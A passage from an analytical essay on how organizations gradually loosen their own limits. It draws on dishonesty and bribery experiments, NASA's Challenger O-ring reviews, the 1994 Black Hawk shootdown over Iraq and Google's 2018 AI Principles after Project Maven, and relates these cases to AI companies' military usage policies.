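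Welsh and colleagues attribute the effect to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the excuses people use to set aside their own standards. Taking 25 cents is easy to excuse, and people can then use the same excuse for larger sums. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed another of the four experiments, in which 92 people judged patterns of dots over 50 rounds and could sometimes profit from a wrong answer. These opportunities became steadily more common for one group and appeared only in the last five rounds for the other. By the end, 12 people in the gradual group (26.1%) were cheating at every opportunity, compared with 3 in the abrupt group (6.5%). The gradual group had also agreed more with excuses for cheating, and the pattern was the same in a fourth experiment with 207 people. The reanalysis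 supports the original analysis but is not a replication, because it uses the same data. Nobody seems to have published a large independent replication.

In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues had participants advise a partner on how much money was in a jar. Depending on the payment rules, exaggerating could help or hurt either of them. People's self-serving lies grew over the session, even though the researchers did not raise the temptation step by step. Brain scans of 25 participants showed a weakening response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next trial, according to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*.

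Reeck and Ariely reanalysed the 25 advisers in the scanner and found that 13 ended up exaggerating at every opportunity when it helped them and harmed their partner, compared with 18 when both sides gained and 2 when the adviser lost money. The difference between 13 and 18 could easily be chance, but the low figure of 2 suggests that self-interest drives the escalation more than habit alone. The study shows that dishonesty can grow without any outside push, but it had no abrupt group, so it cannot show whether small steps get people further than a single jump.

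The evidence for this growth is mixed. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, a die-roll study, dishonesty fell slightly over time. The finding was exploratory, and the paper suggests that pay rules could explain the difference from Garrett and colleagues' result, since they paid for one random trial and the die-roll study paid for all the correct ones. Dan Ariely co-wrote both the 2016 study and the reanalysis, and Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes evidence of fraud in data that he and Gino each contributed to a 2012 article on honesty pledges. Ariely denies falsifying data, and the allegation does not concern the 2016 study.

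### Small requests and single opportunities

*Compliance Without Pressure* (Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, 1966) tested whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, which salespeople call getting a foot in the door. A caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later the same caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. The figure was 33% for women who had agreed to answer questions but had not yet answered any.

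In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign in the householder's front garden telling people to drive carefully. Only 17% of householders agreed when asked directly, but 76% did if they had earlier accepted a tiny sign about safe driving from someone else. Even signing a petition to keep California beautiful raised agreement to nearly half. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who say yes once may start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. Many later experiments found much smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed them in 1983 and found that the average effect was weak, and that nearly half of the studies that fitted the theory's conditions showed no effect or the opposite one.

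People in these experiments were in a similar position to a company whose customer asks for a modest exception and later, after the work has gone well, for a larger one. But the participants did nothing wrong by agreeing, so the experiments provide little evidence about misconduct.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which severe bribery was more likely when the opportunity came abruptly than when it came gradually, the opposite of a slippery slope. Participants played the heads of companies competing for a contract awarded by a public official. They could treat the official to a banquet, a minor bribe that gave a small advantage, or to a private holiday, a severe bribe that gave a much larger one. Some could offer the holiday straight away, while others first had a chance to offer the banquet. In the first experiment,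 with 86 students, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt group, according to Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. For example, if 20% of the gradual group had offered the holiday, about 55% of the abrupt group would have done so.

Neither the payoffs, which Köbis and colleagues kept constant, nor differences in how participants judged the acts could explain the result. Nils Köbis's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, is that people may be reluctant to be corrupt repeatedly and would rather take the whole benefit at once, especially when the decisions come in quick succession. Someone who bribes twice has to justify it to themselves twice. The researchers made their data and materials public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

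Welsh's and Köbis's results may both be right, because their experiments used different kinds of small steps. Overstating a score for 25 cents hardly feels like cheating. A banquet for an official is plainly a bribe, so giving one uses up some of a person's willingness to be corrupt without making the next bribe any easier to excuse. If so, small steps should lead people further when each one is easy to describe as something other than a breach, and a single jump should be more likely when every step is clearly wrong. Neither team set out to test this.

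### From the laboratory to a company's policy record

A laboratory session usually takes less than an hour, and the same person makes every decision. A company's policy changes can be months or years apart, and an executive's successor inherits the written justification for an earlier exception but not any change in the executive's amygdala. Köbis's explanation is weaker over these longer periods, since people have time to recover their composure between steps.

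Lawyers and journalists can compare a new policy with the old one, while the people judging the jars had only their memories. Reeck and Ariely tested a similar difference with 79 people on the dots task. Half saw a running total of their earnings after each trial, and 45.0% of them came to cheat at every opportunity. The other half saw a running count of their own answers, which made any bias obvious, and only 10.3% did so. A company could likewise show a list of every exception granted so far to the person deciding on the next one. The list would not help if that person saw only the revenue from military customers. In the same experiment, the 22 people who had slid into constant cheating rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the others rated theirs, so people can slide into cheating even when they are aware of it.

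The largest difference is that participants in most of these experiments broke a rule they had accepted, and often hid that they had broken it. A company that openly rewrites its usage policy doesn't break a rule, so the experiments on cheating are relevant mainly when people at the company first thought a use was wrong and later came to allow it for reasons they would once have rejected.

With those limits, the experiments predict different patterns in companies' policy records. If people at AI companies behave like Welsh's students, their policy changes should grow larger over time, with each excuse reused for the next change, and the early changes should be minor enough to pass as routine. Garrett's result also predicts growing steps, but without the customer having to ask for more, and mostly where the company itself gains. Foot-in-the-door research predicts that a company that has carried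 out a small job for the military will be more likely to accept a large request later than one that has not. The foot-in-the-door effect is weak on average, so it is unlikely to be visible in the records of a few companies.

Köbis's result predicts that a company with a valuable contract within reach will make one large change, such as deleting a whole ban, with few small ones before it. Public scrutiny makes this more likely, because a company that expects bad headlines for every loosening has a reason to make the changes all at once. A deletion that looks abrupt can still be the last of several steps if the company had already granted exceptions in private. Gino and Bazerman's result, if it were sound, would predict that employees and reporters object to a large deletion and overlook a series of small edits. Without it, the idea that outside watchdogs miss gradual change has little experimental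 support and has to rest on evidence from real cases.

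## The space shuttle's O-rings, 1981–1986

Over more than four years, NASA accepted a growing departure from its own standard, and its dated reviews record the reasons for each decision. The record ends on 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets.

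### What the O-rings did

Each booster was a steel tube of four segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment slid into a groove in the lower one, and two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, ran around the joint to seal the gap. Putty on the inside shielded them from heat. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push on the putty, squeeze the air behind it and press the first ring, the primary, into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup. The primary had to seal almost at once, because the same pressure forced the joint open, and the gap reached its full width about 0.6 seconds after ignition.

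Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any burn therefore meant that the joint was not working as designed, however well it had sealed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to a bridge in an appendix to its report (Feynman, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*). If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, and it would be wrong to say the bridge has a safety factor of three.

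NASA also had a more general rule, dating from 1977, that most shuttle systems be "fail-safe", meaning the crew could still end the mission safely if one part failed. The second ring was supposed to make the joint meet this rule, but tests that year showed the two halves of the joint bent apart under pressure, which loosened both rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as having no backup. The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so NASA waived the rule for it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA approved the waiver so the launch could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this.

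### Each burn and the reason for accepting it

Inspectors first found a burned ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint, one of the joints that workers assembled at the launch site. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol later concluded that a small hole in the putty had let a jet of gas strike one spot on the ring.

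In February 1984 a flight came back with burns in a field joint and a booster's nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report and calculated a margin. It estimated that a jet of hot gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of 0.005 inches, or about 5%. The top-level review approved the next flight on that basis, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The design had allowed no contact with hot gas, but NASA now allowed burns up to a limit. Feynman criticized the model behind the limit because its curve was fitted to scattered data. Some points lay at twice the value the curve gave, so a burn twice as deep as predicted was plausible.

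NASA's leak test was also causing some of the damage. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the two rings, and because they worried that putty might hide a bad seal, they raised the pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. According to the Commission, 12% of flights had damage in a nozzle joint when the test pressure was 50, 56% when it was 100 and 88% when it was 200. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed when questioned that the leak test could cause the main problem.

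The shuttle launched on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in a field joint on each booster, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have the same trouble, but called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". For the top-level review in February, staff cut an 18-page briefing to a single page that did not mention temperature. They justified the risk by citing the rings' short exposure to gas, the 1984 review, and the presence of a second ring, although NASA had formally stopped counting on the second ring two years earlier.

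A flight in April 1985 did worse damage. A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas burned 0.171 inches into it, nearly twice the predicted maximum. The secondary ring held but lost 0.032 inches. Mulloy said the prediction applied only to rings that sealed. He placed a "launch constraint" on the problem, which required managers to address it before every flight, then waived the constraint each time, including for Challenger. Thiokol blamed a leak test that was too weak to reveal a bad seal, so nozzle joints were then tested at 200 pounds per square inch, the pressure that blew more holes in the putty. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint cast doubt on the one for the field joints. He answered that the field joints were already getting the stronger test.

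Some engineers at Thiokol no longer accepted the reasoning. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that it had been a mistake to fly "without fear of failure" while studying a fix. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Three weeks later Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters. They recommended faster work on a solution and said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

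### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low 20s °F at the Florida launch site. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch under it.

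Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that a senior executive, Jerry Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision, and after about half an hour the company recommended launch. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not.

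The engineers also argued their case less well than the data allowed. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had got past rings on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. The managers looked only at flights with damage, and these were spread across the range:

| Launch | Joint temperature | Damage to field joints |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | 53°F | Burns in two joints, gas past the primary rings |
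| February 1984 | 57°F | Burn |
| January 1986 | 58°F | Burn |
| April 1984 | 63°F | Heat marks |
| November 1981 | 70°F | Burn |
| August 1984 | 70°F | Burn |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Gas past the primary rings in two joints |

Including the undamaged flights reveals a link between temperature and O-ring damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those twenty sank, so the condition of its O-rings is unknown. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison.

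The engineers' limit of 53°F resulted from the earlier decisions. It was the temperature of the coldest previous flight, which also had the worst gas leak in a field joint. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions, "normal being within the data base we had". By the next morning the air had warmed to 36°F, but the joint that failed was at about 28°F.

### Vaughan's account and its rival

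Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) sets out the theory behind the term normalization of deviance. Vaughan concluded from the documents that engineers and managers had followed their procedures and sincerely believed that the joint was safe. In a repeating cycle, inspectors found a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, engineers compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted, so the standard moved without anyone deciding to abandon it. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her description of the process as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She also rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows that the gun is loaded and she thought the people at NASA did not.

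In the rival account, managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode engineers who had told them the launch was dangerous. Psych Safety's summary of *The Challenger Launch Decision* attributes this view to the Commission and the press before Vaughan wrote. There is good evidence of pressure. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Commission found that nine in 1985 had already strained the system. Thiokol also had a contract to protect. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor, and the Commission concluded that the company's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer".

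The evidence that managers knew they were gambling is much weaker. Hardy said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, which someone determined to launch whatever the danger would be unlikely to say. Mulloy did not mention the call to the senior managers who made the final launch decision. He may have been concealing it, but he testified that he regarded the matter as settled at his own level, and his earlier conduct is consistent with that. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, told the Commission that the booster project had not classed burned rings as an anomaly, so no reports on them went up through the anomaly system. People hiding a known danger might have done the same, but Vaughan's theory would also predict it.

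Feynman found a similar loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines, where there was no last-minute argument to explain it. Under the usual aviation standard, a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure, and an engine part could fly for only half the time that two samples had run without failing. NASA's limit for certain blades became 1,375 seconds, the running time at which a crack had appeared. Later, officials argued that only a blade broken all the way through should count as a failure.

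Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules goes too far, however. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and managers at that level had never heard of this one. Her account better explains the years up to 1985, when reviewers accepted each burn without a crisis forcing them to. Pressure does more to explain why Thiokol changed its position in half an hour. Vaughan did not deny that pressure mattered, telling Times Higher Education that outside circumstances "trickle down through the organisation in very subtle and insidious ways". On the night before the launch, they may have done so by shifting the burden of proof.

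In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. The agency had redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, but it apparently hadn't learned that surviving a problem on past flights doesn't make the next one safe. In a chapter of *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan argues that past decisions by politicians, engineers and managers together caused both disasters, and that information again failed to pass between layers of the agency. The Columbia investigation reached similar conclusions, but it isn't independent support for her theory, because she largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report.

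### The five questions

The steps are distinct and dated, and they mostly go in one direction. The first burn, in 1981, was the deepest measured on a primary ring in a field joint, so damage to those joints did not get steadily deeper. But reviewers accepted worse kinds of damage over time: first a shallow burn, then gas getting past a primary ring, then a primary ring that had failed completely. The launch constraint of July 1985 tightened the restrictions, but it never stopped a flight. The case differs from practical drift, in which everyday practice moves away from an unchanged written rule, because reviewers kept writing down new limits.

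People took the lack of an accident as proof of safety, a mechanism Volokh describes. For example, the single page for the February 1985 review cited the 1984 review as part of its justification.

It is harder to tell whether managers would have accepted each burn if they had not accepted earlier ones. Schedule pressure was present throughout and could have led them to do so anyway. But it does not explain why engineers who wanted to stop the launch also took 53°F as their limit. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 had he known that the joint had no reliable backup, though this was easy to say after the accident. Schedule pressure and the earlier acceptances probably both contributed, but there is no other space agency with the same joint and a looser schedule to compare.

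None of the several possible stopping points held. The fail-safe rule was the best of them, because NASA had written it down before anyone wanted an exception and had a clear reason for it. The agency waived it in writing in 1983. The 53°F limit was much weaker. Thiokol proposed it on a call hours before a launch, and Mulloy asked whether it was "truly logical" that the system had to be at 53°F to fly. Rizzo and Whitman would expect that challenge to any number without a reason behind it. No one on the call had the job of defending a limit, and the Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

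On the last question, the 1984 decision looks partly like a revision. The test with the cut ring did not depend on any earlier flight, and it might have persuaded a designer in 1977 that a shallow burn was survivable. After April 1985 the case is one of erosion. The test could no longer justify flying with any joint whose primary ring failed to seal, because the burn had gone far beyond both the predicted maximum and the tested depth. The leak test gave reviewers a new explanation, but they had no comparable proof that the joint was safe, and they relied heavily on the fact that the shuttle kept returning safely.

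### Where the comparison with a usage policy fails

Thiokol's position on the night of the call resembles that of an AI company with a military customer. It was a supplier with a large government contract, its technical staff wanted to refuse, and the customer wanted it to justify refusing rather than going ahead. The two cases are much less alike in how people find out that a limit has moved too far.

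The O-ring joint had a physical limit. When the rubber did not spring back in time at 28°F, the error was plain to everyone, and the Commission could recover pieces of the booster and question the people involved. A usage policy may have no such limit. A company could allow intelligence analysis, and later allow help with choosing targets, and go too far without any obvious failure.

People at NASA also agreed that losing a crew was unacceptable, and disagreed only about how likely it was. By contrast, people disagree about whether a company should help an army choose targets at all, and a company that comes to allow it may have changed its values without misjudging any risk. Calling the change normalization of deviance assumes that the original policy was right, a question the accident largely settled in the shuttle's case.

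The lack of an accident is also weaker evidence for a company than it was for NASA. After almost every flight, inspectors could take the boosters apart and measure the rings, and the measurements contained a warning, though managers misread it. A company may have no logs to check whether its last exception went well, and then a year without complaints is little evidence that it did.

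## The 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters over Iraq

People can also abandon a limit without changing its wording. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. It was the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft since the end of the Cold War, according to TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New in Modern Air Warfare*. Several written rules that should have prevented it were still in force, but by then the units involved were working in ways the rules did not describe.

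The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and its allies began in 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. The allies barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. A US radar plane, an AWACS, circled over Turkey. Its controllers were supposed to direct allied aircraft in the zone and identify unknown ones.

The helicopters were flying from Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, to Irbil, much deeper in it. They were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. About an hour after the helicopters entered the zone, the F-15s entered to check it for hostile aircraft. The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had left Zakhu, but the F-15 pilots did not know they were in the zone.

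The lead pilot soon found a slow, low-flying aircraft on his radar. Military aircraft carry a device that answers coded radio queries so pilots can tell friends from enemies. His first query got no friendly answer. An encrypted query got a friendly answer for about a second, then nothing. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice. The first time, a controller told him there was nothing on the radar at that spot. The second time, a controller confirmed a radar return but did not mention friendly helicopters, although the AWACS was picking up friendly signals from them.

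Each pilot then flew past once to look. The lead pilot later said he had looked for three to four seconds, and his wingman for two to three. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks, which had extra fuel tanks on their sides, for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew. He asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two" and later said he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile.

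### What the rules required and what people did

In 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress, reviewed the Air Force's inquiry. Its report, *Operation Provide Comfort*, covers the main written rules, which were in a daily schedule and an Airspace Control Order that every crew had to read. An officer aboard the AWACS, the Airborne Command Element, represented the director of operations and could order fighters to break off. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes how daily practice came to differ from these rules.

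| Rule or plan | Practice | How the gap arose |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters sweep the zone before anyone else enters | Black Hawks flew in first | An official exception, which nobody told the F-15 pilots about |
| The daily schedule lists flight times | It listed the helicopters only "as required" | The Army's plans changed daily, and details came too late |
| Aircraft switch identification codes on entering the zone | Black Hawks kept the outside code | Their pilots seem not to have known about the inside code |
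| Aircraft switch radio frequencies on entering the zone | Black Hawks stayed on the old frequency | The task force's commander heard that this was safer, because they lacked anti-jamming radios |
| One controller hands aircraft to another at the border | The first controller kept the helicopters | Nobody had written a procedure for helicopters |
| Pilots report unidentified aircraft to the command officer | The F-15 pilots did not | Disputed |

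Only some of these gaps were shortcuts. Officers approved the exception to the sweep rule, and someone gave the commander a safety reason for the radio arrangement, but neither decision reached the other people who depended on the rule. The order required F-15 pilots to turn off their anti-jamming mode when talking to certain aircraft without the new radios, but it did not list the Black Hawks among them. As a result, the F-15 and Black Hawk pilots could not have talked even on the same frequency.

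Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the wrong code in the zone and that no one had ever corrected them. The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that the wrong code was why the F-15s got no reply to the first kind of query. An Air Force analysis later found that on some of the lead pilot's attempts, his equipment should have shown a reply whatever code the helicopters used, so using the wrong code, though against the rules, may have made no difference.

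Senior officers had little chance of noticing the gaps. Leveson and colleagues note that the operation had no formal system of feedback or audits. The commander of the task force often flew as a passenger on the helicopters and thought the AWACS was monitoring them well. He also flew F-16s, saw the helicopters' schedule at their briefings, and assumed every squadron had it. But the head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron, which never flew such missions, had not asked for it.

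Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993 they had complained about fighters locking radar onto them too often and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters' pilots. The helicopter pilots got new radios only after the shootdown.

### Snook's model of practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, had been a victim of friendly fire. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the accident to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes the four stages of his model in detail. The stages differ in how much the units depend on one another at the time and in whether people follow the rules or do what their immediate task seems to need.

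Planners design rules for the worst case. They assume a crowded sky in which every unit relies on the others, and they add overlapping safeguards because nobody wants to be blamed for leaving one out. Once the operation starts, units follow these rules in conditions that seldom call for them. A helicopter that spends a few minutes just inside the border gains little from being handed to another controller and back.

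Units then adapt the rules to their own work. Their shortcuts save effort and do no visible harm, so nobody has a reason to revisit them, and this stage can last for years. The operation flew more than 50,000 hours without a major accident before April 1994.

The last stage comes when an unusual event makes the units depend on one another again. Each unit then acts on the assumption that the others are following the written rules, even though it has stopped following some of them itself. On 14 April the helicopters went much farther into the zone than usual, while the fighters were sweeping it. The F-15 pilots assumed that no friendly aircraft could be there before them. The command officer, who had overheard the intercept, expected the pilots to ask for guidance before firing. The controller responsible for the helicopters thought they were still near the border, because they usually were.

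Leveson and colleagues largely agree with Snook that local practice had drifted from the rules, but they dispute some of the causes. Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that made it harder for two controllers to communicate. They reply that controllers normally did not hand over the helicopters even when the terminal worked. If they are right, the missing handover is a better example of drift than Snook's account suggests.

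The model has a weakness as a general theory. Bisbey points out that researchers have gathered all their information on practical drift after accidents, and that hardly anyone has tested the idea directly. They have therefore looked mostly at shortcuts that ended badly. According to the course notes *Rasmussen and practical drift*, written procedures for complex work are always incomplete, so some departures from them are necessary. Almost any organization has a gap between rules and practice, so finding one does not show that a disaster is coming.

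### Drift or indiscipline

The officers who ran the operation blamed the pilots more than the system. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored the command officer's order to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft, which he thought was outside the zone and might be bait for a trap. Afterwards the director of operations told the F-15 squadron's representative that the command officer's word was final and that the Airspace Control Order must be followed. Officials told GAO that the episode was well known among the fighter pilots. Because a senior officer had restated the rule only days before the shootdown, it is hard to argue that it had quietly fallen out of use.

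The task force's commander also thought that rivalry with F-16 pilots had made the F-15 pilots rush. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown by a fighter, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. Other officials saw no need to rush. The helicopters were so slow that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them before they left the zone.

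In an opinion that GAO reprints, the accident board's president instead blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the top, and wrote that the lead pilot had acted within the rules of engagement. The board's report did not discuss the pilots' duty to report unidentified aircraft to the command officer. Its legal adviser explained that the officer already knew about the intercept, and that reporting to him "may not have been common practice". The board may have been right that the missing report made little difference, but by citing common practice, its adviser judged the pilots by custom instead of by the written order. The board also accepted a former commander's testimony that the command officer had no authority to make decisions, although the order of December 1993 made that officer's directions final.

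Drift probably explains why the pilots were wrong about who was in the zone and why nobody corrected them. It does not explain why they fired after one brief look each, when the rules were meant to slow them down, and that was probably indiscipline. GAO concluded that it was difficult to predict whether a direct report to the command officer would have changed the outcome.

### When the text stands still

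NASA's reviewers recorded each new limit on O-ring damage, so an investigator could trace the normalization of deviance from one review to the next. In Iraq, people gradually drifted from the written rules, which stayed the same. An investigator who read only the orders would have wrongly concluded that fighters swept the zone before other aircraft entered and that every pilot knew who else was flying.

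Someone who compares archived versions of an AI company's usage policy has the same problem, because the comparison can reveal a rewritten rule but not one that staff have stopped applying. It is more useful to know whether anyone regularly checks what customers do with the model against what the policy allows. The check has to cover a reasonable sample of real use, because an executive who hears only from the best-run customer could be as misled as the commander who attended the F-16 briefings. A company without logs from a classified network cannot check how the model is used there.

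It also matters whether the company records its interpretations. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether fuel deliveries for a bombing raid count as logistics. If the reviewer writes down the decision and the reason, colleagues can challenge it, and an outsider might one day examine the dated record. If the reviewer only tells the customer by phone, the next reviewer may follow the same practice without knowing the reason for it. People can disagree sharply about what an unchanged policy permits, as they did over a drone trial involving OpenAI.

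Everyone who relies on a rule needs to know about its exceptions. A sales team might agree to looser terms with one agency without telling the engineers who maintain the classifiers, much as officers let the helicopters in early without telling the fighter pilots. Several organizations may also each have good reason to rely on another to catch misuse, with the result that nobody checks. The company might trust the army's lawyers, the army might trust the software firm that installed the model, and the firm might trust the model to refuse.

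After the shootdown, the military added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule, painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades and made hundreds of other changes. Bisbey warns that organizations tend to overcorrect after a failure, and that extra procedures can widen the gap between rules and daily work and start the cycle again. A company that responds to a scandal with a ban too broad for its reviewers to apply would run the same risk.

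### Evidence of a slide

The steps in this case are hard to date. The operation's plan dates from July 1991 and was not updated when the mission changed that September. A job that had linked the Army's helicopter staff with the Air Force's planners disappeared at about the same time. But there seems to be no record of when controllers stopped handing over helicopters, or of whether they had ever handed them over. Leveson and colleagues say only that the practice had "probably evolved over time". So the evidence that practice differed from the rules in April 1994 is much stronger than the evidence that it had moved away from them gradually.

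The most likely mechanism was saving effort. This resembles Volokh's administration-cost slope, except that nobody replaced the rule that was too much work to apply. One departure from procedure may have led to another, since a controller who kept control of the helicopters had no reason to tell their pilots to change frequency. Most of the others seem to have arisen separately and become dangerous in combination.

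Shared conditions could have caused most of the gaps, even if none had led to another. The Army and the Air Force had separate chains of command that met only near the top, and they had bought incompatible radios. The AWACS crews were overworked and came for rotations of about 30 days. On the day of the shootdown, the crew was working together for the first time. It had done one of the two simulator sessions it was supposed to have, and the simulator's information did not list Black Hawks as friendly. Experienced staff were on board to explain how things were really done, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to read and nap. But the F-16 squadron obtained the helicopters' schedule under the same conditions, so they did not make every gap unavoidable.

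The best stopping point was the command officer's power to call off an intercept. There was a clear reason for that power, and it held in the incident a week earlier, though only after several attempts. The officer on duty that day overheard the pilots and stepped in. On 14 April the officer on duty also overheard the pilots, but waited for them to ask. He testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly.

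The sweep exception and the radio arrangement look like small revisions, because each had a reason that did not depend on earlier departures. The other gaps were drift, because nobody had decided to change the rule, but there is little evidence that they were erosion.

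## Google, 2018–2026

Google changed its main restriction on military use publicly, so the order of events is much clearer than for the lapses in Iraq. The company adopted the restriction in 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract, and removed it in 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

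### Project Maven and the staff revolt

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google's software labelled the cars, buildings and people in the images, which could help human operators choose targets for strikes. The employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the project and to enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology", according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

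Diane Greene, a Google executive, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once Google had delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. This was a slippery-slope argument of Volokh's cost-lowering kind, and Maven did grow. Google left the project, as the staff had asked, but Palantir took over the work, and the programme is now worth $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

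Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that about 4,000 people eventually signed and dozens resigned in May. Google still did not cancel the contract. Contractors usually have a duty to keep working during a dispute, and Trope points out that stopping would also have hurt the performance record that agencies check before awarding contracts. Google instead announced that it would not seek a follow-on contract.

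### The list of 2018

Pichai published the company's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, days after Google confirmed that decision, according to Associated Press' *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018). Most of the text set out aims such as safety and fairness. One section, "AI applications we will not pursue", listed what Google would neither design nor deploy:

- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm"
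- weapons, and anything else with the "principal purpose or implementation" of causing or directly facilitating injury to people
- tools that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The list was narrower than the policy the staff had demanded. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The ban on harmful technologies, unlike the bans on weapons and surveillance, allowed Google to accept a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". When judging a likely use, Google would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. The list might have allowed Maven, since the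 principal purpose of labelling objects in a video is arguably not to injure people.

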